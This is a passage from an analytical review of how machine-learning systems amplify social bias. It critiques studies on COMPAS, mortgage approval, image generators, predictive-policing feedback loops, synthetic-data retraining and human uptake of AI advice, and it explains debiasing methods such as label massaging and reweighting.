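A larger problem is that, according to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's appendix, the model was trained to predict the score COMPAS had already given, not whether the person was arrested again. They explain the amplification by saying that models trained for accuracy on biased arrest data treat traits associated with being Black as signs of risk, but this model was learning to imitate COMPAS. The results show that a copy of COMPAS can exaggerate the disparity in the original's scores, but not how far COMPAS itself exaggerated the disparity in the arrest records used to build it. Measuring that would require those records. Cofone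 and Khern-am-nuai infer that COMPAS probably amplifies bias at least as much, because common models perform better than it does, but better performance on one task does not show how much another model amplifies bias.

The claim that race caused the higher scores also depends on comparing people who are alike in every other relevant way. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they controlled for criminal history and socioeconomic status, but their table of variables lists neither past arrests nor income. It does list sex, year of birth, marital status and legal status. Two people could therefore count as similar even if one had five previous arrests and the other had none. Part of the 12% to 19% may reflect longer criminal records. Those records may result from unequal policing, but that would be a different finding from COMPAS scoring two people with the same record differently.

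The table also includes what appears to be the recommended level of supervision. If that recommendation depends on the score, controlling for it could hide some of the racial difference. The paper also presents its estimates as percentages, but two of the three methods fit logistic regressions, whose coefficients can't be read directly as percentages.

Some smaller details make the result hard to reproduce. The main text counts scores of six and above as high-risk, while the appendix starts at five. The 60,789 records are split almost equally among scores for reoffending, violence and failure to appear in court, so they probably represent about a third as many assessments. These problems don't show that COMPAS is fair. The drop from 0.482 to 0.376 is reasonable evidence that a common model can widen a disparity in its labels, but the causal estimate is much weaker evidence.

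### Mortgages and the choice of measure

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite the earlier mortgage study, *AI and Housing Discrimination* (Zou and Khern-am-nuai, 2022), as support from a different field. It is better suited to testing amplification because its labels are the lenders' own decisions. Zou and Khern-am-nuai used 2.9 million applications and trained logistic regressions to predict approval. They report two comparisons between the lenders and a model. The gaps and ratios in the second comparison are derived from the reported approval rates.

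| | Black applicants approved | Other applicants approved | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison: lenders | 18.1% | 39.6% | 21.5 points | 0.46 |
| First comparison: model | 11.1% | 33.7% | 22.6 points | 0.33 |
| Second comparison: lenders | 17.9% | 39.7% | 21.7 points | 0.45 |
| Second comparison: model | 10.7% | 28.1% | 17.4 points | 0.38 |

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's figure of "over 13%" is the fall in the ratio in the first comparison, which is 12.9 percentage points. The ratio also falls in the second comparison, so by that measure both models amplify the disparity. If the disparity is measured by subtraction instead, the first model barely widens it and the second narrows it by more than 4 points.

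The two measures give different results because the models approve fewer people of every race. Only 38% of applications in the data were successful, so when the facts are unclear, "declined" is more likely to be correct, just as "woman" was for the photographs of cooking. Black applicants already had the lower approval rate, so a drop of a few percentage points removed a larger share of their approvals. Comparing refusals instead makes the models look like an improvement, because Black applicants went from 36% to 24% more likely than others to be refused.

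A Black applicant's chance of approval fell from about 18% to 11%. Subtracting the rates makes that loss look less serious than it is, and their ratio doesn't show that other applicants also lost approvals. Publishing all four approval rates would avoid both problems.

The lender would not have noticed the problem from accuracy figures, because the second model matched the lenders' decisions for 92.6% of Black applicants, compared with 86.8% of others. High accuracy is easy to achieve in a group that lenders usually refuse. Lenders had refused 82% of the Black applicants, so a model that refused all of them would have matched 82% of the decisions.

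The study's causal claims have the same weakness as the COMPAS paper's. The seven numerical variables it lists do not include a credit score, so differences in credit history might explain some of the difference in approvals that it attributes to race. This matters less for measuring amplification, which involves comparing the model with the lenders' decisions, whatever the reasons for them.

Reducing amplification may lower accuracy only slightly. Zhao and colleagues adjusted their model's predictions after training to bring the proportions closer to those in the training data. This removed 40% to 48% of the average amplification and lowered performance by at most 0.13 points, although men still filled only 20% of the cooking roles. Zou and Khern-am-nuai went further and nearly equalised approval rates, reducing the gap to 1.5 points. Agreement with the lenders' decisions then fell from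 87.2% to 84.4%, which is a loss of accuracy only to the extent that those decisions were right.

### Why image generators are a different case

An image generator turns random noise into a picture, so different noise gives different pictures. It therefore lacks the obvious cause of exaggeration found in systems that choose the likeliest answer. If 25% of the engineers in its training data are women, it could, in principle, show women in a quarter of its pictures of engineers.

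Seshadri and colleagues tested this with 62 occupations and four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They measured amplification for each occupation by taking the gap between the share of women and 50% in the generated images, then subtracting the same gap in the training images. The fall described earlier came in steps as they made the captions and prompts more alike.

| Training images used as the baseline | Prompts | Average amplification |
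|---|---|---|
| Captions that mention the occupation | Short prompts | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that do not state a person's sex | Short prompts | 8.66 points |
| Only captions that resemble the prompts | Short prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions together | Short prompts | 4.35 points |
| Captions that mention the occupation | The same captions | 0.68 points |

People tend to mention a person's sex when it is unexpected. Captions stated it for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Images whose captions leave it out are therefore more stereotyped than the collection as a whole. Women were 25% of all engineers in the training images, but 10% of those whose captions did not state sex. Given a prompt that also left out sex, the generator drew women 10% of the time, the same share as in the training images with similar captions.

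The final figure of 0.68 understates the generator's amplification because many of the captions specify a man or a woman. The generator produced the specified gender 98% of the time, which leaves little room for amplification. For captions that specify neither, amplification averaged 2.05 points. It also varied by prompt. With both restrictions in place, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" but 8.72 for "A portrait photo of".

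These results explain much of the imbalance, but they don't remove it. Most people who ask for a picture of an engineer don't specify the person's sex, and they still get a smaller share of women than the training collection contains. Developers need to know the cause because rewriting captions might help more than adding pictures of women.

Some image generators amplify bias without using prompts, so mismatched prompts cannot explain every case. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained such generators on handwritten digits, 90% of them sixes and 10% nines. A small model with two encoding blocks, which turn an image into more abstract features, produced almost the same proportions, but deeper models produced an even larger share of sixes. Deeper models also amplified the imbalance in a set of celebrity portraits, 58% of which showed women. The paper attributes the amplification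 to more abstract features, not to the number of parameters.

The settings used to generate images can also affect how much a trained model exaggerates a pattern. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) changed only the sampling procedure, the steps by which the model turns noise into a picture, and found that some settings altered the bias without retraining.

### What remains unknown about language models

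Language models have a similar setting, called temperature, that controls how often they choose less likely words. By lowering it after training, a company could amplify a bias that the model had only reflected. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model completes a sentence about a cook with "she" 67% of the time and "he" 33% of the time, matching its training text. At 0.5, the probabilities are squared and rescaled, so "she" would rise to 80%, and at 0 the model would write "she" every time.

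Training has several stages. A model first learns from a large body of text, and its developers then usually train it on people's judgements of its answers. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers should study how models change during training, says that each stage could amplify, preserve or reduce a bias. The first stage may build in associations from the text, while the second may weaken them or add the preferences of the people judging. The paper finds no studies that measure, through all the stages, how imbalances in the training data are connected to biases in the finished model.

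That gap in the research is a reason for caution about the claim in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that language models typically exaggerate the biases in their training data. A stereotyped answer to a short question could come from amplification, from the sampling temperature, or from a part of the training text that was already more stereotyped than the rest. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need access to the training text. They could then compare a model's answers with passages that resemble the question, and repeat the comparison after each stage of training.

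## Amplification over time through feedback loops

A model's outputs can affect the training data of later models in three ways. Decisions based on them can determine what gets recorded, as when police find crime only where they patrol. Later models can train on text, images or labels that earlier models produced. And people can adopt a model's bias and pass it on in their own decisions and writing.

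Depending on the feedback loop, bias can keep growing, level off, stay at its initial level or shrink. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* compares amplification to compound interest, with each generation of models multiplying the bias by a factor β. If β were 1.1, a gap of 20 points would reach 52 points after ten generations. The paper offers this as a toy model, without data, and a constant β is a poor guide to how bias changes over time.

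### Patrols and crime records

Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the police hold 60 past records from the first and 40 from the second, perhaps because they used to patrol the first more heavily. Each round, they add 10 new records, and they find crime only where they patrol.

Suppose police patrol two districts, the first has 60% of past crime records, and a patrol produces the same number of new records on average in either district. If police divide patrols in proportion to past records, the first district supplies an average of 6 in every 10 new records, so its expected share stays at 60%. If they send every patrol to the district with more records, all 10 come from the first, so its share rises.

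| Rounds | Patrols in proportion to records | Every patrol to the first district |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 40 (60%) | 60 and 40 (60%) |
| 10 | 120 and 80 (60%) | 160 and 40 (80%) |
| 100 | 660 and 440 (60%) | 1,060 and 40 (96%) |

Allocating patrols in proportion to recorded crime neither widens nor corrects the historical imbalance, however much data the police collect. Sending every patrol to one district is like the image model that labels every cook "woman", but each prediction about where to patrol also adds to the evidence for the next one.

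*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with an urn of red and black balls. Each ball stands for a crime record, and its colour shows the district. Every day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and send an officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour.

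When the two districts have the same crime rate, the expected share of red balls stays constant, as in the proportional example, but chance can move the share in any single city. In the long run, the share settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each color. A few chance records early on can therefore permanently change how a city divides its patrols, especially if it starts with few records. A city that starts with 60 red balls and 40 of the other color will probably settle between 50% and 69% red, while one that starts with only 6 and 4 will probably settle between about 30% and 86%.

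Even when patrols are assigned in proportion to recorded crime, any difference in crime rates between two districts creates a runaway feedback loop. If an officer finds crime on 11% of visits to one district and 10% of visits to the other, the first district should get about 52% of patrols. But whatever its current share of patrols, it supplies a slightly larger share of new crime records, so its share of patrols keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100%.

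This theorem describes the long-run limit, which can take a very long time to approach. If each district started with 50 records and chance played no part, the one with more crime would reach a 60% share after about 7,000 records and 90% only after more than a trillion. With a larger difference in crime, the shares would diverge sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of daily drug use as the true crime rates. The district with more past records eventually received every patrol, although it had only 56.7% of the two districts' combined drug use.

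Reports from residents weaken the loop because people can call the police from a district that officers never visit. The last column below shows the results of Ensign and colleagues' formula for the Oakland rates when crimes that officers discover and crimes that residents report are weighted equally.

| Districts compared | Busiest district's true share | Its patrols, using discovered crimes only | Its patrols, using both |
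|---|---|---|---|
| The two with the most past records | 56.7% | 100% | 60% |
| The one with the most and one chosen at random | 61.0% | 100% | 66% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that some error remains, but in these examples residents' crime reports remove most of it, assuming that people in both districts report crime equally well.

### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding some of the discovered crimes. When an officer finds a crime, the police draw a second ball and record the crime only if that ball is the other colour. They therefore discard more records from the district they visit more often.

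In the example with 60 and 40 records, suppose officers make 100 visits and find crime on 10% of them. They find 6 crimes in the first district and keep 40% of the records, and find 4 in the second and keep 60%, so each district adds 2.4 records on average. As these accumulate, the first district's share of all records falls towards 50%. Giving records less weight the more often their district is patrolled would have the same effect without discarding any.

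A police force could apply this correction without access to its software's inner workings, because it changes only the inputs. Ensign and colleagues tried it in simulations of PredPol, a widely used commercial program. Without the correction, the patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the true crime ratio. The correction made them fluctuate around that ratio, though still with a lot of noise.

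The correction cannot help a force that sends every patrol to one district, because there are no new records from the other district to keep. It also assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go, so it does not remove bias in whom they arrest.

### A field experiment in Los Angeles

All of that evidence comes from mathematics and simulation. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed real arrests from an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Either a forecasting algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, produced the map, and the officers did not know which.

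| Division | Map | Black or Latino share of arrests | Arrests inside the boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | Analyst | 80.4% | 33 | 14.9 |
| | Algorithm | 80.0% | 61 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 72.4% | 34 | 7.0 |
| | Algorithm | 72.4% | 57 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | Analyst | 96.1% | 102 | 10.3 |
| | Algorithm | 97.3% | 208 | 10.7 |

The shares are calculated from all arrests of Black, Latino and white people anywhere in the division. They hardly differed between the two kinds of day, and total arrests did not rise significantly in any division. Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled, but the algorithm had picked places with much more reported crime, and arrests per crime stayed level or fell.

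Brantingham and colleagues' findings are good evidence against the claim that predictive policing always makes arrests more racially unequal. They are weak evidence about feedback loops, because the algorithm learned from reports of burglary and vehicle crime, mostly made by victims, rather than from arrests. In Ensign and colleagues' model, too, no runaway loop occurs when the police rely only on reports. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system learns from arrests.

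The design would also have missed any effect that built up over months, because the two kinds of map alternated in the same divisions and both would have been affected. The analysts' maps may also have been biased, in which case the algorithm only matched their bias. The number of arrests inside the boxes was small. In Southwest, the Black share of these arrests was 70% with the analyst's maps and 76% with the algorithm's, a difference that could easily be chance but could also be real. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the forecasting method, which is another reason for an independent replication.

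Some feedback loops change people's lives as well as the records. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* gives the example of a sentencing model that recommends longer prison terms for one group. Longer terms may make it harder for people to find work and housing after release, so more of them reoffend, and the next model learns from accurate records of those new crimes. Reweighting the records would not fix this, because the system has helped to cause the difference in reoffending between groups. The paper gives no data on how often this happens.

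### Models trained on the outputs of other models

When a model's outputs become training data, the result depends heavily on how much new human data is added with them. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes a program that tags photographs. Some users write their own tags and others accept the program's. The developer later collects all the tagged photographs from the internet and trains a new version on them.

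Suppose that people contribute *m* new examples in each round and the current model contributes *k*. Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that, under certain conditions and after any number of rounds:

total amplification ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

The formula comes from finding the point at which the data stops changing. Let *b* be the extra bias in the training data compared with the original human data. A model trained on this data has extra bias of at most b + δ. In the next batch, a fraction k/(m + k) comes from that model, and the rest comes from people and has no extra bias. The data therefore stops changing when b = (b + δ) × k/(m + k), which gives b = δk/m. Adding the last model's δ gives the formula.

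Suppose the invented bank's training data starts with a 20-point approval gap, and the model's gap is always 10 points wider than the one in its training data. If loan officers still decide half of all new applications, the model's gap cannot exceed 40 points. The limit rises to 70 points if they decide one in five, and the formula sets no limit if they decide none.

The officers must also keep deciding as they did before the bank had a model. If they start to imitate the model, their decisions no longer move the data back towards the original gap.

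### When the loop is stable

Taori and Hashimoto tested the formula on three tasks. In the first, half of the pictures showed dogs. They retrained a classifier for 90 rounds, and it supplied 80% of the new labels itself. The share of pictures it labelled "dog" rose by 0.8 percentage points, while its accuracy improved by 1.6 percentage points because it had more data. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the small increase in bias.

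Gender bias grew much more in the second task, which drew on the same collection of photographed activities that Zhao and colleagues used. Taori and Hashimoto chose activities in which women made up 60% to 80% of the people shown, and about 70% overall. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, it labelled 97% as women. For activities with mostly men, the labels shifted toward men instead. Most of the amplification therefore happened in the first round of training, before any feedback, and the loop then brought the bias close to its maximum.

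In the third task, sentence completion, the result depended on how the model chose its words. *Nucleus sampling* picks each word at random from the most likely ones, while *beam search* looks for the most probable continuation overall. A separate program rated 23% of the human-written data as toxic, but only 14.5% of the first model's output. After 13 rounds, the figure was still 14.5% with nucleus sampling but had fallen to 11.5% with beam search. A feedback loop can therefore reduce an undesirable trait if the model already produces it less often than people do.

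Beam search also made the text more repetitive. Taori and Hashimoto used the average number of quotation marks in a completion as a sign of repetition. It rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search and from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling. The increase with beam search exceeded the formula's upper bound, probably because they had estimated δ from the first model, and later models diverged further from their training data.

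These results suggest that a loop is more stable when a model reproduces the proportions in its data instead of always giving the most likely answer. Networks that fit their training data almost perfectly often reproduce its proportions even when, like the dog classifier, they output the most likely label. To exploit this, Taori and Hashimoto trained a language model for five times as long. With beam search, its final version averaged 0.8 quotation marks instead of 5.7, but the longer training made it much worse at predicting new text.

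### Repeated training on synthetic text

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that each round of training on synthetic (model-generated) data compounds the bias of the previous round, but experiments only partly support this.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had it write synthetic biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the process five times. In one version, the model continued the opening words of real biographies, and in the other, it wrote whole biographies from three real examples.

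A higher gap score below means a larger difference in how well the model identifies men's and women's professions. The knowledge score is the percentage of correct answers on a general multiple-choice test, where guessing would get about 25%.

| Round | Gap, continued biographies | Knowledge, continued biographies | Gap, whole biographies | Knowledge, whole biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
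| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of declining quality appear. The first-round results fit this conclusion, especially for continued biographies, where the gap score rose and the knowledge score hardly changed. But by the third round, the knowledge score had fallen sharply in both versions, and a developer who ran the knowledge test would have noticed the decline.

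They also point out that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, kept improving. But they measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement may only mean that the synthetic biographies were becoming more predictable.

With whole biographies, the gap peaked in the second round and then fell almost to its starting level. The model's overall accuracy at identifying professions also fell, from 80% to 72%, which may have left less room for a gap between men and women. Another measure of social bias doubled with continued biographies, while a test of how often the model preferred stereotyped sentences showed no clear trend. Whether this loop amplifies bias therefore depends on the measure and on how the model writes its data.

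*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues, 2025) found that a feedback loop can pull high and low levels of bias towards the middle. The researchers gave a model 50 writing instructions, had it produce five new ones from each, and fed those back in for three generations, without retraining the model. They measured bias mainly by the share of instructions that were much closer in meaning to typically male topics than to typically female ones, or the reverse.

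| Starting level | Share at the start | Share after three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Medium | 18.0% | 13.4% |
| High | 27.3% | 20.3% |

Kattamuri and colleagues interpret this as movement towards a level built into the model, at around 11% to 13%. The direction of change fits that interpretation, but after three generations the high group was still far above that range, and the low group's starting share was just four instructions out of 50. A second measure, which counted stereotyped pairs of pronouns and jobs, rose from 20% to 34% in the low group and from 47% to 58% in the medium group, and stayed at about 54% in the high group, so this measure may settle at a much higher level. If models do have such a level, starting with less biased data would reduce bias only temporarily.

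Synthetic data can also cause problems without a long feedback loop. Baggio (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, describes a researcher who finds that people from deprived areas make up 15% of the population but only 0.5% of a medical dataset, and generates artificial patients to fill the gap. The new dataset looks representative, but the artificial patients are based on patterns in very few real ones. Baggio argues that this may amplify bias, but concedes that the generating models are usually too opaque for anyone to tell whether it has. The argument is a reason to test such data against real patients before relying on it, but it doesn't show that amplification is common.

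These experiments used small models and few rounds, and none follows a series of commercial models as the web fills with machine-written text. Commercial developers can mix in human writing, which Taori and Hashimoto's formula suggests would help.

### People who adopt a model's bias

Human data stabilises a feedback loop only while people keep their own views. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether they do. Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on these answers and then showed its judgements to 50 new people. In a parallel experiment, people took the classifier's place.

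| "More sad" answers | With a classifier in the middle | With people in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53% | 53% |
| Classifier or people who learned from them | 65% | 55% |
| New group, before advice | 50% | 51% |
| New group, while receiving advice | 56% | 51% |

In the last of six blocks of trials, the new participants who received the classifier's advice answered "more sad" 61% of the time. They gave each answer before seeing the classifier's judgement of that group of faces, so they had learned to see the faces as sadder rather than simply copying its answers.

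The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with only 3% changed to "more sad", it showed a bias of 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight bias toward "more sad", it gave that answer every time.

People also trusted advice more when they thought it came from a machine. When advice disagreed with their answer, they changed it 33% of the time for AI advice and 11% for human advice. When Glickman and Sharot swapped the labels, people changed their answer 32% of the time for human advice described as AI and 17% for AI advice described as human. The same tendency can be useful. In a separate task, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate.

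Judgments of faces and emotions are only loosely related to historical bias, so Glickman and Sharot also used Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Seshadri and colleagues examined. When asked for a financial manager, it produced a white man 85% of the time. One hundred people repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%. Glickman and Sharot did not measure how long the effect lasts.

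The researchers call the process a feedback loop, but they did not train a second classifier on the last group's answers. A 3-point bias in the first group became a 15-point bias in the classifier, and bias in the next group rose by about 6 points. If later rounds behaved the same way, the human bias would roughly double each time until it neared its limit. But people outside the laboratory also learn from friends, work and experience, which would weaken the effect.

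### Biased advice in hiring and first impressions

Wilson and colleagues studied hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). According to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), people who worked without AI chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When they received recommendations from an AI system that favoured one race, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. The AI therefore introduced a bias rather than enlarging one they already had. An employer that kept these choices as training data would record the AI's bias as human judgement.

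Biased advice can also push people away from a stereotype. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), 782 people across four experiments chose words to describe strangers in photographs. Without advice, they tended to choose stereotypically male words for men and female words for women. They then repeated the task with new faces and recommendations they believed came from an AI.

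Recommendations that matched the stereotypes increased people's tendency to use more male-typical words for men than for women. Recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes reversed this bias instead of removing it.

Stereotyped advice was more persuasive than the opposite advice. In the second experiment, people's choices showed 46% of the gap built into the stereotyped advice, but only 29% of the gap built into the opposite advice. People accepted male-typical words for women as readily as female-typical ones, but were less willing to accept female-typical words for men. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 turned the recommended words into short descriptions, the opposite advice became more persuasive, and the difference between the two kinds of advice was no longer statistically significant.

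Advice with neutral descriptions removed people's usual bias in the third experiment, where GPT-3.5 was instructed to use the chosen words exactly, but not in the fourth, where it could phrase the descriptions freely.

The recommendations stayed on the screen while people chose, so Allan and colleagues measured how far people follow advice, not whether their beliefs changed. The difference may not matter much for a feedback loop, because a manager who follows a biased recommendation without believing it still adds a biased decision to the records.

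### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that feedback loops between chatbots and their users could eventually entrench a society's beliefs. The paper defines *lock-in* as a state in which some ideas become dominant and persistent while alternatives fade. Racism is one of its examples of a harmful belief that a population might settle on, so an old prejudice could outlast the conditions that produced it.

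Feedback loops can amplify a belief through double counting. Suppose a user thinks a claim is probably true and tells a chatbot so. The company trains its next version partly on what users say, and the new version repeats the claim. The user takes this as independent support and becomes more confident, although she is partly hearing her own opinion again. The next version then learns from her more confident statements.

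Qiu and colleagues turn this into a model with one chatbot and N − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate the same number. Each user keeps making new measurements and also listens to the chatbot. Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the chatbot's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. They prove that the group never settles on the true value if:

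(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1. But the condition is harder to meet if the chatbot gives each user less weight as the number of users grows. If it takes an average, so that λ₁ = 1/(N − 1), the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. The theorem also does not give the size of the final error, so a group that locks in a value very close to the truth still counts as a failure.

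Qiu and colleagues then used a small OpenAI model to simulate 100 users who held opinions on one of four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round the users consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising all of their opinions. On every topic their views converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the mechanism can operate in ordinary language, but copies of one model instructed to trust an authority are much more alike than real people.

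Qiu and colleagues looked for field evidence in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three version changes they could study, as they would expect if new versions had learned from earlier users. When they followed the most active individuals, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant.

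Qiu and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. A new version may have attracted different uses. The measure also counts the ideas people mention, not what they believe, so someone who asks a chatbot about fewer moral topics has not necessarily changed her mind about any of them. Qiu and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which a browser extension would alter chatbot answers for a random selection of users and researchers would compare how the two groups' views develop.

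## Can curation remove bias from decision records?

If biased records lead to biased models, one remedy is to change the records before training. Hiring, credit and welfare records are easier to change than most data because they are tables. A developer can delete a column, drop old rows, change labels or give some rows more weight. But every such change assumes something about what fair records would have looked like, and the table rarely contains the facts needed to check that assumption.

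### Deleting the protected trait and its proxies

The simplest change is to delete the column that records sex or race. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) measured how much this helps by training decision trees on four sets of public records. Decision trees sort cases with a series of simple questions. The gap below is the difference between two groups' shares of favourable predictions.

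| Records | Gap with the trait | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit files | 11.1 points | 9.3 points |
| US census, high or low income | 16.5 points | 16.7 points |
| US communities, high or low violent crime | 40.1 points | 38.1 points |
| Dutch census, high- or low-level job | 34.9 points | 17.9 points |

Deleting the trait nearly halved the gap in the Dutch data but changed the gaps in the other datasets by about two points or less, because other columns can reveal the trait. The US income records, for instance, list each person's role in the family, such as "husband" or "wife". The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Historical bias in AI systems* (2020) identifies browsing history and financial transactions as less obvious proxies for sex. A model that marks people down for buying products popular with women will reject women more often than men.

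A developer can delete proxies as well, but many of them carry useful information. Weekly working hours, for example, differ between men and women and also help predict income. When Kamiran and Calders removed sex and then, one by one, the columns most correlated with it, both the gap and the accuracy fell. Almost all of their other methods gave a better trade-off between the two.

Columns that look harmless individually can also reveal a protected trait in combination, which is why Amazon could not be sure that editing individual terms had fixed its hiring tool. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure this by training a second model to predict the protected trait from the remaining columns. If it predicts the trait well, the model making the decisions could be using the same information.

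### Using only recent years

If conditions used to be more unequal, a developer can discard the oldest records. The Australian Human Rights Commission illustrates the trade-off in doing so with a fictional lender with 20 male and 20 female applicants. Income affects who gets a loan, and the pay gap between Australian men and women narrowed from 24.7% in 2014 to 20.8% in 2019, so old data make women look like worse customers than they now are.

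| Training data | Rejected applicants | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From 2015 | 3 women | Historical bias |
| From 2017 | 2 women | Historical bias |
| From 2019 | 1 man and 1 woman | Too little data |

Moving the start year from 2017 to 2019 does not reduce the number of rejections, but it divides them equally between men and women. The Commission invented these results, so they show that the trade-off exists but not how large it is.

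Losing data matters most for small groups. Suppose the hypothetical bank has ten years of records on 500 minority applicants and approved 40% of them. With 500 applicants, chance typically shifts the approval rate by about two percentage points. If the bank keeps only the last year of records, which covers 50 minority applicants, chance typically shifts the rate by about seven points.

The illustration is also optimistic because the Australian Human Rights Commission treats historical bias as a problem of outdated data. Women's pay was still 20.8% lower than men's in 2019, so a lender with current data would still have a reason to prefer men.

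### Changing the labels

Instead of deleting information, a developer can change labels that seem unfair. Kamiran and Calders call their version *massaging*. It relabels some rejected members of the disadvantaged group as hired and the same number of hired people from the other group as rejected, so the total number of hires stays the same. The number of pairs to change is:

M = gap × size of one group × size of the other / total

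Suppose an employer hired 30 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women. The gap is 40 points, so M = 0.4 × 50 × 50 / 100 = 10. Relabeling ten rejected women as hired and ten hired men as rejected gives each group 20 hires.

To choose whom to relabel, the method trains a model on the original records and ranks people by their predicted chance of being hired. It then relabels the highest-ranked rejected women as hired and the lowest-ranked hired men as rejected. This limits the changes to borderline cases, but the ranking comes from the same biased decisions that the method is supposed to correct.

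A ten-person example that Kamiran and Calders use to explain the method shows how this can go wrong. The employer hired four of five men and two of five women, so the method equalizes the rates by changing one woman's record to hired and one man's to rejected. The ranking gives a native woman with a high-school education a 40% chance of being hired and two non-native women with university degrees a 2% chance each, so the method changes the native woman's record to hired. It changes the record of the only non-native man the employer had hired to rejected. The gap between men and women disappears, but the hiring rate rises from five in six to six in six for natives and falls from one in four to zero for non-natives.

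Reviewers can correct some labels more reliably than others by going back to the files. A second reviewer may be able to tell whether a welfare application contained an error, but no reviewer can find out whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid.

### Adding missing cases

Developers often try to fix a biased dataset by adding records from underrepresented groups. Ceccon and colleagues tested how much missing records matter, using five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group's training records, changed some or all of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and varied the strength of the proxies for group membership. They then tested the models on data to which they had added no bias. Missing records caused less discrimination than researchers usually assume, while biased labels combined with proxies could be far more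 harmful.

Adding records with biased labels can therefore make a model more biased. At the invented bank, adding southern records to the training data of a model trained only on northerners would teach it the officers' stricter income rule for southerners.

Ceccon and colleagues describe their test data as unbiased, but the data include COMPAS records, whose labels may already reflect unequal policing. Their experiments measure the effect of adding more bias to such records, not the total effect of the bias in them.

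### How reweighting works

*Reweighting* leaves every label alone and changes how much each record counts in training. Kamiran and Calders, who call it reweighing, use this formula:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have a given combination of group and label if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the share that actually have it. The employer with 50 male and 50 female applicants hired 40% of them. If hiring were unrelated to sex, hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the records. They make up only 10%, so each one gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.1 = 2.

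| Record | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired man | 30 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.67 | 20 |
| Rejected man | 20 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 30 |
| Hired woman | 10 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 2 | 20 |
| Rejected woman | 40 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 30 |

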